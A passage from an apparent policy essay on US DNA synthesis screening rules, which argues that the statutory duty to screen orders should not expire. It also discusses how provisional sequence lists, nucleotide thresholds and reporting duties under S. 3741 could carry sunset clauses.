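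Much therefore depends on whether screening really takes little money, time and work. Besides the price of the software, it brings false alarms and delays, and Esvelt, who supports the new federal policy, expects that policy to create a huge amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, one of which is that legitimate customers can still get genetic material at low cost and with little friction. Auditors will have to find out whether suppliers meet that goal.

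Critics of permanent duties can quote the sponsors of S. 3741, who complain in their opening statement that slow biosecurity policy "becomes outdated quickly". Gronvall points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. If attackers switched to those methods, researchers would keep paying for checks that stopped few people. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks but also recommends expanding the American industry that screens orders for suppliers. That industry may be useful, but it would have a strong interest in keeping the duty to screen, much as Swiss farmers had in keeping the moratorium on GM crops.

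The effect of a lapse is less certain. Suppliers began screening voluntarily in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*), and many would probably continue. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. Sentinel Bio's other goals include getting more than 80% of suppliers to screen and keeping attackers from finding out which ones don't. Suppose exactly 80% screen, they catch every dangerous order, and one report to the police ends the attempt. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 20% chance of success, while one who knows which suppliers don't screen is almost certain to succeed. If an expiry date were published years ahead, everyone would know when suppliers could legally stop screening.

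The same secrecy makes it harder for legislators to cast an informed vote on renewal. If evaluators published which suppliers had failed to catch test orders, attackers would know which ones to order from. Evaluators could publish the average miss rate and show legislators the details in private, but outsiders would then have to take part of the case on trust.

On balance, the duty to screen should not expire. The burden of screening is probably small compared with the harm it may prevent, and an accidental lapse in the duty could have permanent effects. Making it easier to narrow what suppliers screen for would better address the critics' complaint.

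### Expiry dates for lists and thresholds

The two-year limit described earlier suits provisional entries on the list of sequences because each entry depends on a specific claim that someone can check, but the limit works only if officials have enough staff.

Suppose software provisionally adds 200 sequences a year to a list, 40 of them dangerous, and officials have time to examine only 60, chosen at random. They would confirm about 12 dangerous sequences and remove 48 harmless ones, leaving 140 unexamined. If provisional entries never expire, the list gains 112 harmless sequences a year, or 560 after five years. If they expire after two years, those harmless sequences are removed, but so are 28 dangerous ones from each year's additions.

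Neither problem would arise if there were enough staff to examine all 200 sequences. With fewer staff, officials should start with the sequences that look most dangerous and move the rest to a lighter check instead of letting them go unchecked. For example, a supplier might still verify the customer but no longer hold the order for review. Congress could add this to a new version of S. 3741 in a sentence or two, though paying for the reviewers would be harder.

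Numerical thresholds also go out of date. As computing gets cheaper, more harmless models pass a limit such as 10<sup>23</sup> operations, while better training methods may let a dangerous model stay below it. How well the limit of 50 nucleotides works depends on how easily people can join shorter fragments. If a threshold simply expired, nobody would know whether the duty covered every order or none, so the expiry clause has to supply a replacement.

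The replacement could be a limit that suppliers like less. For example, the 50-nucleotide limit could fall to 30 after four years unless NIST confirmed that 50 was still safe. Suppliers, who hold much of the evidence, would then have a reason to share it before the deadline. But shorter sequences match harmless DNA by chance more often, so if NIST missed the deadline for lack of money, suppliers could face many false alarms. A short automatic extension for a late review, such as the six months in the model clause, would reduce that risk.

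The model clause already lets its reporting duty expire, but such a duty needs to be in a statute. If Congress had passed a four-year reporting duty in October 2023, instead of leaving the matter to an executive order, the duty would still be in force, and legislators would have three years of reports to consult when deciding whether to renew it.
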